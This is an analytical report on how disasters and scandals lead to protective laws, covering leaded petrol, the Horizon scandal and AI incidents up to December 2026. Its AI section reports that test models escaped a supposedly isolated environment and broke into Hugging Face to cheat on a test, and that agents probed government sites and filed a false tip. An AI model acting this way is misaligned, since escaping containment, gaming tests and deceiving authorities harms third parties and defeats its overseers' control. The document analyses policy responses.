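Granger causality tests whether one thing predicts another, so something else could cause both the scandals and the rules. A market crash, for example, can expose frauds and also give politicians another reason to act. The result held when the model controlled for financial crises. It weakened, but was still significant at the 10 per cent level, when the model allowed for anything that affected all countries in the same year. That adjustment may also remove some of the real effect, because large scandals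 cross borders. When Hail and colleagues counted only accounting scandals and accounting rules, scandals no longer predicted regulation once the model controlled for economic conditions.

Scandals also tend to follow new regulation, which is harder to interpret. Firms may move their misconduct to areas that the new rules don't cover, or the rules may make existing conduct scandalous, in which case a rise in scandals can mean that the law is working. For example, many American companies treated bribes to foreign officials as a normal business expense until Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought more than 50 cases under the Act over the next twenty years.

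### Changes over time and between countries

Scandals predicted regulation only after the Second World War. Hail and colleagues suggest that politicians felt less public pressure before then, when fewer governments were democratic and wars or colonial rulers often brought new laws. Newspapers from before the war are also harder to search, so the team may have missed more events from those years.

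From 1970 onwards, neither scandals nor regulations significantly predicted the other. Governments may still have responded to scandals, but the model could have missed this because it recorded only whether a country had at least one scandal in a given year. Scandals across all 26 countries rose from about 4 a year before 1970 to 33 a year afterwards, and Britain had just six years without one between 1970 and 2015, which leaves few scandal-free years for comparison. The measure also treats a year with one minor scandal the same as 2002, when the United States had 26 scandals, including the WorldCom fraud that pushed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act through Congress.

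In separate tests for each country, scandals significantly predicted regulation in 14 of the 26, most strongly in Israel, Greece, South Korea and India. Regulation predicted scandals in 15. Chance would produce far fewer such results, but the basic version of the country tests did not control for economic growth. Scandals and regulations both became more common as economies grew, so a country with few of either in 1880 and many of both in 1980 could show a link even if its scandals did not lead to any regulation.

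The sample also leaves out the many frauds that never caused an outcry. Hail and colleagues found only 12 clear cases of deregulation and excluded them from the main analysis. Such a count would rarely include weaker enforcement or narrow exemptions, which did much of the damage to Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Repeated events

Reform may depend more on a series of events than on a single one. In *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, O'Donovan (2017) argued that the accumulation of events matters more than how rare each one is, because repetition makes it easier to agree on the problem and what to do about it. She tested this on American states' decisions to adopt policies for buying out flood-prone land, using indices of disasters over the ten years before each decision.

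The results only partly support the idea. Single events still appeared to trigger change, as the standard theory predicts. The accumulation of events over the previous three years also mattered, but the paper describes this finding as exploratory. The results therefore support adding repeated events to the theory, but do not show that they matter more than single events.

Enron and WorldCom fit the argument, as do the Tazreen fire and Rana Plaza. But both pairs are famous because reform followed the second event, and a list of such successes leaves out repeated events that led to no reform. In the 85-country study, more frequent hazards were not associated with better policy. Repetition may help only when the events are similar and close together and somebody has a proposal that addresses them all. A flood, a drought and an earthquake in the same country would count as three events in a database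 but would not strengthen the case for any particular law.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree in large part because they measure different stages of the legislative process. Large events often increase public concern, and a legislator can easily respond by introducing a bill. Passing the bill requires a majority, and the event may not have changed which side has one. This is why mass shootings clearly affect the number of bills introduced but have no detectable average effect on how local legislators vote.

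Averages can also hide large effects that cancel out. If a shooting leads one state to tighten its gun laws and another to loosen them, the average change can be zero even though the law changed in both. The gun studies suggest that the direction depends largely on which party is in power. Gun control is an easy issue in Culpepper and Lee's sense, because most voters already know what they think about it. An event therefore mainly gives each side a reason to do what it already wanted. Few voters have firm views on accounting rules, which may be why the evidence from corporate scandals points more consistently towards regulation. However, the scandal study left out deregulation, so it would have missed most changes in the other direction.

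None of these studies shows how often disasters in general lead to protective laws. The hazard studies measure government planning, and the corporate study measures rules for investors. None covers factory fires, dangerous drugs or polluted rivers, which led to many of the best-known protective laws. Those laws usually impose costs on a particular industry, which has more reason to resist them than anyone has to resist a flood warning system. Such laws could well follow disasters less often than the corporate figures suggest, but finding out would require a comparable count of industrial disasters.

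## Which harms produce focusing events and which do not

Even a complete count of industrial disasters would leave out the harms that never produce one. Lead from car exhaust built up in children's bodies for about fifty years, but it never did enough visible damage in a single day to make a headline. Birkland's definition helps an observer judge an event that has already happened, but judging whether a harm is likely to produce an event requires looking at the harm itself.

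### Six conditions

The cases so far suggest six conditions that affect whether a harm produces a focusing event. The judgements in the table are based on a few well-known cases, and nobody has tested them on a sample of harms chosen in advance.

| Condition | For a focusing event | For a protective law |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt onset** | Necessary, but abrupt news of a slow harm is enough | Helps |
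| **Victims whom people can see together** | Usually necessary, though one famous victim can stand for the rest | Helps |
| **A traceable cause** | Helps | Necessary |
| **A breached norm** | Helps | Helps |
| **A feasible remedy** | Helps a little | Necessary |
| **Victims or allies with political weight** | Helps | Almost always necessary |

In the early 1980s AIDS killed thousands of Americans, many of them gay men, drug users and members of minorities, while politicians avoided the subject. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard write in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020) that the Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of AIDS in 1985. His death hardly changed the death toll, but it gave a slow epidemic a distinct event and a victim the public knew. Hudson was also rich and well connected, so we can't tell from this case whether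 the sudden news mattered more than the victim's standing.

No famous victim has drawn public attention to antibiotic resistance as Rock Hudson did to AIDS. Bacteria become resistant over many years as doctors overprescribe the drugs. Patients with resistant infections die in different hospitals, and many were already ill with something else, so even their families may not think of them as victims of resistance.

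Doctors could trace limb defects to thalidomide because such defects were otherwise very rare. If the drug had made a common heart defect slightly more common, they might never have noticed. Legislators can fund relief or research while a cause is unknown, but they can't restrict something nobody has identified. A link across a whole population is enough to justify a rule, even if nobody knows which factory poisoned which child. A court deciding one person's claim usually requires more evidence.

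A breached norm helps reformers by making people angry, but a protective law can pass without one. The Dutch parliament passed the Delta Act after a flood that nobody had caused. Norms can also change while the harm stays the same. Nixon (2011), in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, points out that in 1961 Frantz Fanon, a theorist of anticolonial revolt, used a spray gun full of the pesticide DDT as a favorable image for resistance. A year later, *Silent Spring* led many readers to see DDT as a danger.

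Boin and colleagues quote the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky: "no solution, no problem". Officials have little reason to publicise a harm they can't stop. The response depends on whether legislators believe that a remedy exists, so an industry has good reason to insist that there is none. Even when a remedy exists, a society may knowingly live with a threat because too many people depend on its source, such as cheap antibiotics or petrol cars.

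Harm to people without political weight can continue even when it is sudden and everyone knows who is responsible, as it did in the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests there, and the islanders had no vote in American elections. According to Nixon, the US Atomic Energy Commission itself called the islands "by far the most contaminated place in the world" in 1956, but the tests continued until 1958.

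### Creeping crises and slow violence

Researchers have two terms for harms that fail several of these conditions. One is the creeping crisis, which Boin and colleagues define as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. Earlier incidents foreshadow it, attention to it varies, and the authorities don't deal with it adequately. The incidents may even delay a proper response, because officials treat the symptom and people stop worrying while the threat keeps growing. Politicians also have a reason to stay quiet, since declaring a crisis invites questions about why they did nothing before.

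A creeping crisis can still produce a focusing event. For years, experts warned that Dutch drug gangs were becoming more violent and corrupting public institutions, but politicians did not make the problem a priority. On 18 September 2019, an assassin killed Derk Wiersum outside his home in Amsterdam. Wiersum was a lawyer for a key witness against a gang leader. The next day, politicians said they were shocked and called for a coordinated response.

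The concept of a creeping crisis describes such cases but can't explain why the authorities responded inadequately, because an inadequate response is part of its definition. It also doesn't measure how fast a threat develops. Boin and colleagues call COVID-19 a creeping crisis, while *During Disaster* puts it among threats whose signs build up rapidly.

Slow violence is Nixon's term for violence that "occurs gradually and out of sight", such as the effects of toxic waste or of radioactive debris left by a war. Unlike a creeping crisis, which is dangerous mainly because it may erupt, slow violence is already injuring people and may never erupt. By the time victims fall ill, the cause has often faded from view, and usually nobody counts the casualties. Laws against slow violence rarely show results before the next election. Nixon says politicians therefore treat environmental measures as "last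 in, first out", adopting them when money is plentiful and dropping them as soon as it runs short.

A harm that is out of sight to some people can be visible to others. Uneven Earth's *Slow violence* (2021) cites Thom Davies's objection that the people who suffer slow violence usually notice it. If he is right, publishing more information may achieve little by itself, because the victims already know about the harm and mainly need someone with power to act on what they say.

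### Pressure that fades

In the earlier example, pressure for a new law grew by 1 unit a year until it reached 10 and the law changed. Now suppose that people forget a fifth of the existing pressure each year before the harm adds another unit. The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism:

$$P_t = 0.8\,P_{t-1} + 1$$

Here $P_t$ is the pressure at the end of year $t$. It starts at zero and reaches 1 after one year, 1.8 after two, about 3.4 after five and about 4.5 after ten. It levels off at 5, where people forget as much each year as the harm adds. Pressure never reaches 10, so the law never changes, however long the harm continues.

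In general, pressure levels off at the amount added each year divided by the share people forget each year. For pressure to reach 10, the harm would have to add more than 2 units a year, or people would have to forget less than a tenth of it each year.

Suppose a disaster then adds 4 units. Pressure rises from 5 to 9, which is not enough, and the extra pressure fades by a fifth each year. A second disaster of the same size would change the law if it came within six years of the first, but not after seven. This gives one reason why two similar disasters close together, such as Tazreen and Rana Plaza, can achieve what they might not have achieved a decade apart.

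In reality, pressure doesn't fade at a constant rate, and unions and campaign groups exist partly to keep people from forgetting. Still, the example shows how a steady harm can do more total damage than any disaster without ever forcing a change in the law.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful cars. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Four months earlier, a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, had warned the US Public Health Service that he expected lead dust to linger near the ground on busy streets (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). An official at the Service advised against a government study and suggested relying on the industry for data.

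Workers who made the additive were in much more immediate danger. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that seven died between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924 at factories in Ohio and southern New Jersey. Nobody outside the companies understood the significance of these deaths. In the last week of October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, close to New York City. Another 35 of the unit's 49 workers were severely poisoned, with tremors and hallucinations. A medical examiner alerted the district attorney, and newspapers around the world put the story on their front pages.

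The Bayway workers died within days of one another, in one place, near the country's leading newspapers, and reporters named the chemical "loony gas" after the workers' strange symptoms. Fewer people died at Bayway than at the other two factories, so the number of deaths doesn't explain why Bayway got more attention.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol, and New York's ban lasted more than three years. In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on the additive, where the Ethyl Corporation, the companies' joint venture, announced that it would suspend production and sales. The halt lasted more than nine months.

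A committee of medical experts then studied 252 people, mainly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities. After only seven months, it concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban as long as proper regulations controlled the distribution and use of leaded petrol. It recommended that the Surgeon General write the rules and the states enforce them. The companies resumed sales. According to Kovarik, they improved refinery safety but overlooked the danger to the public.

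| Condition | Workers making the additive | People breathing the exhaust |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt onset** | Five deaths in a week | Lead built up over years |
| **Victims seen together** | One unit of one refinery | Almost the whole population, with few diagnoses |
| **Traceable cause** | Severe poisoning after direct contact | Subtle damage with many other possible causes |
| **Breached norm** | A company had exposed its workers to a known poison | Motorists were buying a legal product |
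| **Feasible remedy** | Safer equipment and handling | Companies claimed that no substitute existed |
| **Political weight** | A prosecutor, scientists and newspapers took up the case | The industry funded most of the research |

The claim about substitutes was false. Kovarik found that General Motors had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and that companies already sold petrol blended with benzene. But the companies repeated the claim at the conference, where one executive called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God".

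*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 warning by Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, that conditions would probably "grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government woke up.

The committee also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further studies. According to Rosner and Markowitz, the government never carried out these studies, and scientists working for Ethyl did the later research. The public therefore had no independent indicator of the harm.

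That began to change in the 1960s. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that children whose teeth contained more lead did worse at school, even after allowing for social background.

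By then, hardly anyone remembered the dispute of the 1920s, and any pressure Bayway had created was long gone. Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers in a 1974 lawsuit over leaded petrol knew about the earlier dispute. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ban the first of its kind, although the paper had covered similar bans sixty years earlier.

A law about other pollutants finally made it practical to remove lead from petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, proposed to meet this requirement with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the company now needed unleaded petrol.

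Technology was only part of the explanation, because older cars could have kept using leaded petrol. The US Environmental Protection Agency had also proposed limits on health grounds in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* explains that the agency thought the law allowed it to act without irrefutable proof of harm. An appeals court panel rejected the agency's rules in 1974, but the full court upheld them in 1976. The average gallon of petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. By 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams per gallon, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. According to Kovarik, the average blood lead level of young children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 in 1996.

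### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches and had to make up any missing money. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office treated them as evidence of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Many others lost their savings or businesses without going to court.

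The Post Office Horizon scandal was public knowledge long before Parliament acted. *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, reported the first cases in 2009, and that year a former sub-postmaster, Alan Bates, founded a campaign group. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that the Horizon software contained "bugs, errors and defects". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Yet by the start of 2024, with a public inquiry under way, courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions.

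The victims were hard to recognise as a group. They worked in separate branches across the country, and Post Office helpline staff told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. Each appeared in court alone, accused of dishonesty, and looked to neighbours like an ordinary thief. The scandal had a traceable cause and involved a shocking breach of norms, but people had learned about it gradually over fifteen years.

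From 1 to 4 January 2024, ITV broadcast the four-part drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear the victims. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May and quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Scotland passed its own act soon afterwards.

Careful newspaper readers could already have known most of what the drama revealed. It mainly put scattered victims into one story and gave millions of people the same reason to be angry in the same week. The government also had other reasons to act. The courts had already established that Horizon was unreliable, in December 2023 an official advisory board had recommended clearing all the victims, and a general election was due within about a year. The drama probably determined when the government acted, and it may also have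 made ministers willing to overturn convictions by statute, which they knew would interfere with the courts and probably clear some guilty people.

The act also did more to correct past injustice than to prevent future harm. Courts in England and Wales could still presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise. The government did not ask for views on changing that rule until January 2025. There was almost no organised opposition to clearing the victims, whereas a new rule on computer evidence would affect many prosecutions.

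### What can take the place of an event

Harms that don't produce a disaster can sometimes get a substitute for one. The main substitutes supply different things, and none works automatically.

| Substitute | What it can supply | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistical milestone** | A date and a memorable number | A trusted body that keeps counting, and someone to publicise the figure |
| **Court discovery** | Internal documents showing who knew what | A valid legal claim, money, surviving records and no settlement that keeps them secret |
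| **Whistleblower** | Inside knowledge of a concealed harm | Access to evidence, protection from retaliation and someone willing to publish |
| **Inquiry** | An authoritative account and months of news | Independence, funding, power to compel evidence and a deadline |
| **Drama** | Characters, and victims whom viewers can see together | Well-established facts, a broadcaster willing to risk a libel claim and a large audience |
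| **Election** | A deadline and a reason for politicians to compete | Voters who care, and a rival who could benefit from the issue |

(Discovery, which English courts call disclosure, is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.)

*During Disaster* suggests that milestones such as 100,000 deaths attracted more attention during the COVID-19 pandemic than the steady rise in cases. This is an observation rather than a statistical result, but it makes sense because a round number gives editors a reason to run the story on a particular day. Lead poisoning from petrol could not have had such a milestone in 1950, because nobody independent of the industry was counting.

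Court discovery is expensive. The Horizon claimants settled with the Post Office for £57.75 million in 2019, but most of the money went to their lawyers and the investors who had financed the case. Discovery can also expose a harm by accident. One of Kovarik's best sources on Bayway is a confidential 1936 DuPont report that survives among the papers of an antitrust suit. Whistleblowers can also help a court case. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC in 2015 that staff could alter branch accounts remotely, and he later testified for the claimants.

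In the model of fading pressure, a milestone or a drama adds several units of pressure at once. An inquiry makes the pressure fade more slowly, unless it reassures people too soon, as the leaded petrol committee did. An election or a technology that makes the remedy cheaper can lower the threshold for a law. Several substitutes for a focusing event may therefore succeed together where each would have failed alone. The Horizon victims had a whistleblower, a court case, an inquiry, a television drama and an approaching election.

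## AI incidents and the laws that followed them

The deaths of teenagers who confided in AI chatbots became public much as the Horizon convictions did, one family at a time, until lawsuits showed what the cases had in common. Lawmakers have also responded to two other kinds of harm from AI. People use it to make sexual deepfakes, fake sexual images of real people without their consent. In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into the systems of several organisations. By early December 2026, the deaths and the deepfakes had led to binding laws. The break-ins, in the news since July, had led mainly to inquiries, bills and voluntary promises.

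### Teenagers and chatbots

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, less than three months after joining Character.AI, where users create and talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died in February 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) quotes Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, telling a Senate subcommittee that hers was the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

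Chatbots leave a written record, which makes this harm easier to trace than most harms that happen in private. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation or alerted them. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. No one can tell from the records whether he would have lived without the chatbot. Character.AI settled with Garcia and with Peralta's family in January 2026, so no court will decide that question in their cases. Legislators can still require safeguards without an answer for each child.

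Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's companion-chatbot bill, SB 243, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and three months before Raine died. The bill could have been a response to Setzer's death but not to Raine's, though the lawsuit Raine's parents filed that August gave legislators another reason to pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October as part of a package of bills (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*, 2025). The law requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks.

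EPIC, a privacy group, reports in its *California Tech Legislation Roundup* that Newsom vetoed another chatbot bill with more substantial limits. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that consumer advocates consider SB 243 friendly to industry, and that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely copied it. Technology companies played a large part in drafting many state bills, and some of the resulting laws exempt most of the popular chatbots. An industry that expects a law can therefore also act as a policy entrepreneur, by having a mild proposal ready when legislators want to pass something.

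California went further on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, which legislators had named "Adam's Law" after Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The new law replaces the earlier law's provisions for minors, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot, and the default settings must limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day.

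So far, this is the opposite of the retreat that Coffee's regulatory sine curve predicts. One likely reason is that new cases kept the subject in the news. By September 2026, NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children.

Tulfo and Liu (2026) report in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* that legislators in 49 states and Washington, DC, had introduced 464 bills since 2025, and that more than half of those states had enacted at least one. The count includes bills on AI in health care, so it overstates the response to the deaths. In April 2026, a US Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors, but by June the full Senate had not scheduled a vote. State attorneys general have turned to existing laws. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Bernard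 and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023 a classmate used AI to make nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them online. Her family spent months trying to get them removed. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Berry campaigned for it. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

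Legislators drafted the act after the event, though part of the idea was older, since members of Congress had been proposing bills against sharing real intimate images since 2016. The act also faced little organised opposition. Large platforms such as Meta and Google supported it, and the main objections came from civil liberties groups, which feared that people would use takedown requests to remove lawful material.

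The European Union's AI Act of 2024 originally banned eight practices, including social scoring and the detection of emotions at work. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists them, and none concerns sexual deepfakes. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, let users make sexualised images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, the EU introduced a ban after the resulting outrage, as part of its first revision of the AI Act.

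The European Commission had proposed that revision in November 2025, before the outrage, mainly to delay and simplify other parts of the act. Members of the European Parliament added a new protection to a bill that was otherwise meant to reduce the burden on companies. They had personal reasons to care, since a study by a German think tank, cited in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), linked fifty of them to deepfake pornography.

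The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That day, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people. One day is too little to judge the ban by, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline.

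### Break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find information that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic, a rival developer, then reported that its own models had gained access to outside systems three times. In September OpenAI said its agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites, and in October Anthropic said one of its agents had submitted a false tip about a homicide in Philadelphia.

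The Hugging Face attack meets most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and most policymakers learned of OpenAI's role when the public did. But it harmed computer systems and caused no physical injuries. Like the Three Mile Island accident, it mattered mainly as a sign that something worse could happen.

People also told different causal stories about it. The Senate subcommittee that held a hearing on 30 September called it "Rogue AI", which directs attention to the software. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, blames OpenAI, which chose the test's goals and deliberately left some safeguards off. In Stone's terms, this makes the attack a case of negligence. OpenAI said it had reduced the safeguards because the test was supposed to be isolated, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies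 to establish safety pact* (2026).

Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, agreed closely with Branch that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. The day before the hearing, a campaign group sued OpenAI under California's existing law on computer access. If such suits succeed, companies could argue that no new law is needed.

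### Which proposals came before the attack

A law passed after an event may have been proposed long before it, as the American rule on drug efficacy was. An AI law could also easily be mistaken for a response to an incident that came after it. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety audits of AI developers, on 6 July 2026, less than a week before the attack on Hugging Face. A historian who knew only that both happened in July might well conclude that the attack led to the law.

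Newsom signed California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, even earlier, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). On 9 September 2026 he signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying organisations that assess AI and registering AI auditors. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, linked the signing to that week's news about AI (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025, and a California State Assembly committee had analysed SB 813 by early July 2026. The break-ins therefore didn't inspire the bills, though they may have helped them pass.

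The leading bill in Congress was also drafted before the attack. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft on 4 June. They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require audits and incident reports, and let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

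Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that another bill, unveiled the same day, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Its sponsors cited the attack, but they had probably started work earlier, since two days is very little time to write a bill. The clearest legislative response is a bill on security standards for AI agents from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, reported on 3 September in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026).

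The same test helps with inquiries. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley opened his on 10 September and focused it on the breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported in September that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The attack probably influenced what the FTC looked for, since in October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents.

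| Measure | When the proposal or inquiry began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 243** | After Setzer's death, before Raine's | Law since October 2025, since strengthened |
| **Adam's Law** | After Raine's death | Signed in September 2026 |
| **Take It Down Act** | After the Texas case | Law since May 2025 |
| **EU ban on sexual deepfakes** | After the Grok images, as an addition to an older bill | In force |
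| **Illinois's audit law** | Before the Hugging Face attack | Signed in July 2026 |
| **California's SB 813 and AB 1405** | Before the attack | Signed in September 2026 |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Before the attack | Still a bill |
| **Kill switch bill** | Unveiled two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Still a bill |
| **Gottheimer and Lawler's bill** | After the attack | Still a bill |
| **FTC inquiry** | Reportedly before OpenAI's disclosure | Under way |
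| **White House accord** | After the attack | Voluntary |

None of the binding laws in the table began as a response to the Hugging Face attack.

### Pauses, promises and an election

Companies acted faster than legislatures. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that four customers responded with a proposed class action, claiming that the companies had broken competition law by coordinating a slowdown. OpenAI still paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, though it could end the pause whenever it liked, and announced three days later that it would not release its newest one.

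In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord promising internal controls, outside auditors and independent committees to review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, unlike the Bangladesh Accord, which unions could enforce in court.

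Federal agencies followed on 16 October with ten practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents while developers train or test agents. Reports differ on whether companies must now disclose incidents. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) says the administration "requires" them to, but *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, says a White House task force "called on" them to. Both rely on Axios. The milder wording is probably more accurate, since neither report mentions a law or a penalty behind the demand.

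Anthropic also gave a few congressional offices its own draft bill. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill would have let the government ask a court to block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that threshold. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. After safety campaigners objected, Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds and change the wording on state laws.

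Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is weak evidence of demand for laws on rogue agents, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose over their use of electricity and water. Still, Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

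### The EU AI Act as a counterexample

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No AI disaster comparable to the Triangle fire or thalidomide had preceded the proposal. Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI in 2019, before she became the Commission's president. Since the Commission has almost sole power to propose EU laws, her promise was enough to put the subject on the institutional agenda.

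Smaller scandals did play some part. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that incidents involving discrimination, secrecy and surveillance had already driven changes in AI policy, such as the pushback against an algorithm that Britain used to sort visa applications. One of the AI Act's original bans, on collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases, closely matches what newspapers revealed about Clearview AI in 2020. The act is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that protective law needs a disaster, but not to the weaker claim that incidents help.

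Laws that pass without a disaster may be easier to weaken. The revision that added the deepfake ban also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026 with one that, in EPIC's view, drops many important safety and testing requirements. But governments also cut back Sarbanes-Oxley and the EU's due-diligence directive, which both followed famous events, so these two cases don't show that the lack of a disaster made the AI laws easier to weaken.

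### Which harms have led to binding law

The six conditions from the previous section help to explain the pattern, although these scores come from someone who already knows which laws passed.

| Condition | Teenagers' deaths | Sexual deepfakes | Break-ins by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt onset** | Partly: months of private conversations, then sudden news of a lawsuit | Partly: gradual spread, then the Grok images | Yes |
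| **Victims whom people can see together** | Partly: separate families, but a few well-known children | Yes, in the Grok case | No: mainly companies and government websites |
| **A traceable cause** | Partly: detailed records, but disputed effects | Yes | Yes, once companies had investigated |
| **A breached norm** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **A feasible remedy** | Yes: crisis protocols, time limits and parental controls | Yes: removal of images and bans on tools | Disputed |
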